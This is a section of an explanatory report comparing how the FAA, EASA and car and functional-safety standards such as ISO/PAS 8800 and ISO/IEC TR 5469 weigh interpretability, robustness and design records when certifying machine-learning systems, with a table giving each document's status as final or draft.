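### Why the two lists rank interpretability and design records differently

Suppose two companies apply for approval of a runway detector. The first has an opaque network with excellent results on all six of the FAA's characteristics but poor training records. The second has an interpretable model and complete training records but no measurements of the model's sensitivity to noise.

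The first company has everything on the FAA's list, although in practice the agency would probably ask about the training, as it did with Collins. EASA would require explanations or additional safety measures and also want the missing records. The second company would fail with both agencies because each requires evidence of robustness. It would also fail with both if it had not defined its operating domain. The agencies therefore agree that requirements and robustness are indispensable, but differ over how much the other two factors add.

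The agencies differ partly because they want the evidence to establish different things. Interpretability and design records are valuable to an agency that wants assurance about how errors entered the model and whether developers removed them, but an agency that wants to know how the delivered model performs can measure its error and sensitivity without those records or interpretability.

EASA also pays more attention to the person using the system. It classifies applications by how a human and the AI share the work, from assistance through teamwork to advanced automation. A pilot who must accept or reject advice needs a basis for deciding, so explanations are part of the system's operation.

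The FAA's list and the DENSO count both rank requirements and robustness above interpretability and design specification. This agreement is weaker evidence for that order than it seems, because both focus on quantities that an engineer can measure on the finished product. A missing explanation is unlikely to rank high on either list, even if it contributes to accidents.

### Cars and general functional safety

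In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no agency approves a pedestrian detector before it goes on sale. Technical standards instead influence what carmakers demand from suppliers and what they can say in their defence after an accident.

In 2018, Borg and colleagues concluded that the car safety standard ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of neural networks. Engineers at their workshops did not know what complete test coverage would mean for a network, or whether they could treat a wrong classification like a random hardware failure. Borg and colleagues thought resolving the conflict would probably take new standards rather than small changes to ISO 26262.

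ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is such a document and supplements ISO 26262. It emphasizes refining requirements and designing data sets, which makes it closer to EASA's approach than to the FAA's six measurements. Because each project justifies its own requirements, two carmakers could both follow it and accept very different rates of undetected pedestrians.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, from January 2024, applies to functional safety in any industry and sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not sufficient, but engineers can identify other methods that achieve the necessary properties. For Class III, they can't identify such methods. A short decision tree might belong to Class I. A pedestrian detector would belong to Class II only if its makers could find suitable methods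 for each property that safety depends on.

The report discusses vague specifications, changing surroundings, malicious inputs and a lack of transparency as sources of risk, but does not rank them. Because it is a technical report, it contains no requirements for products to meet. ISO and IEC planned a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

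### Which documents are final

Most of the aviation documents are still drafts. EASA presented its first proposed regulations as a response to the European Union's AI Act. They set out a general framework that could later extend to other parts of aviation. A second proposal would apply the framework to individual areas, such as aerodromes. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned to publish this second proposal in 2026, but in September AVweb still described it as a future step.

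The joint aviation standard is also late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft between August and mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), presented to the FAA that August, gave June 2026 as the publication target. In late October 2026, the European working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

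| Document | Type | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | Draft guidance, extended to advanced automation and reinforcement learning | Published in June 2026; EASA took comments until 12 August |
| EASA's first AI regulations (NPA 2025-07) | Proposed rules | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses still due in September |
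| The FAA's six characteristics | Expectations described to industry | Not a regulation; the FAA agrees on the evidence project by project |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | Publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification for road vehicles | Published in December 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report without requirements | Published in January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Planned technical specification | Still a draft in 2025 |

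ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. A PAS is initially valid for three years, so ISO has to decide by the end of 2027 whether to extend, replace or withdraw this one.

Work on the aviation standard would continue after publication of ED-324. EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information, a document on use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning in June 2027. Until then, applicants will have few worked examples beyond the approvals that other companies have negotiated.
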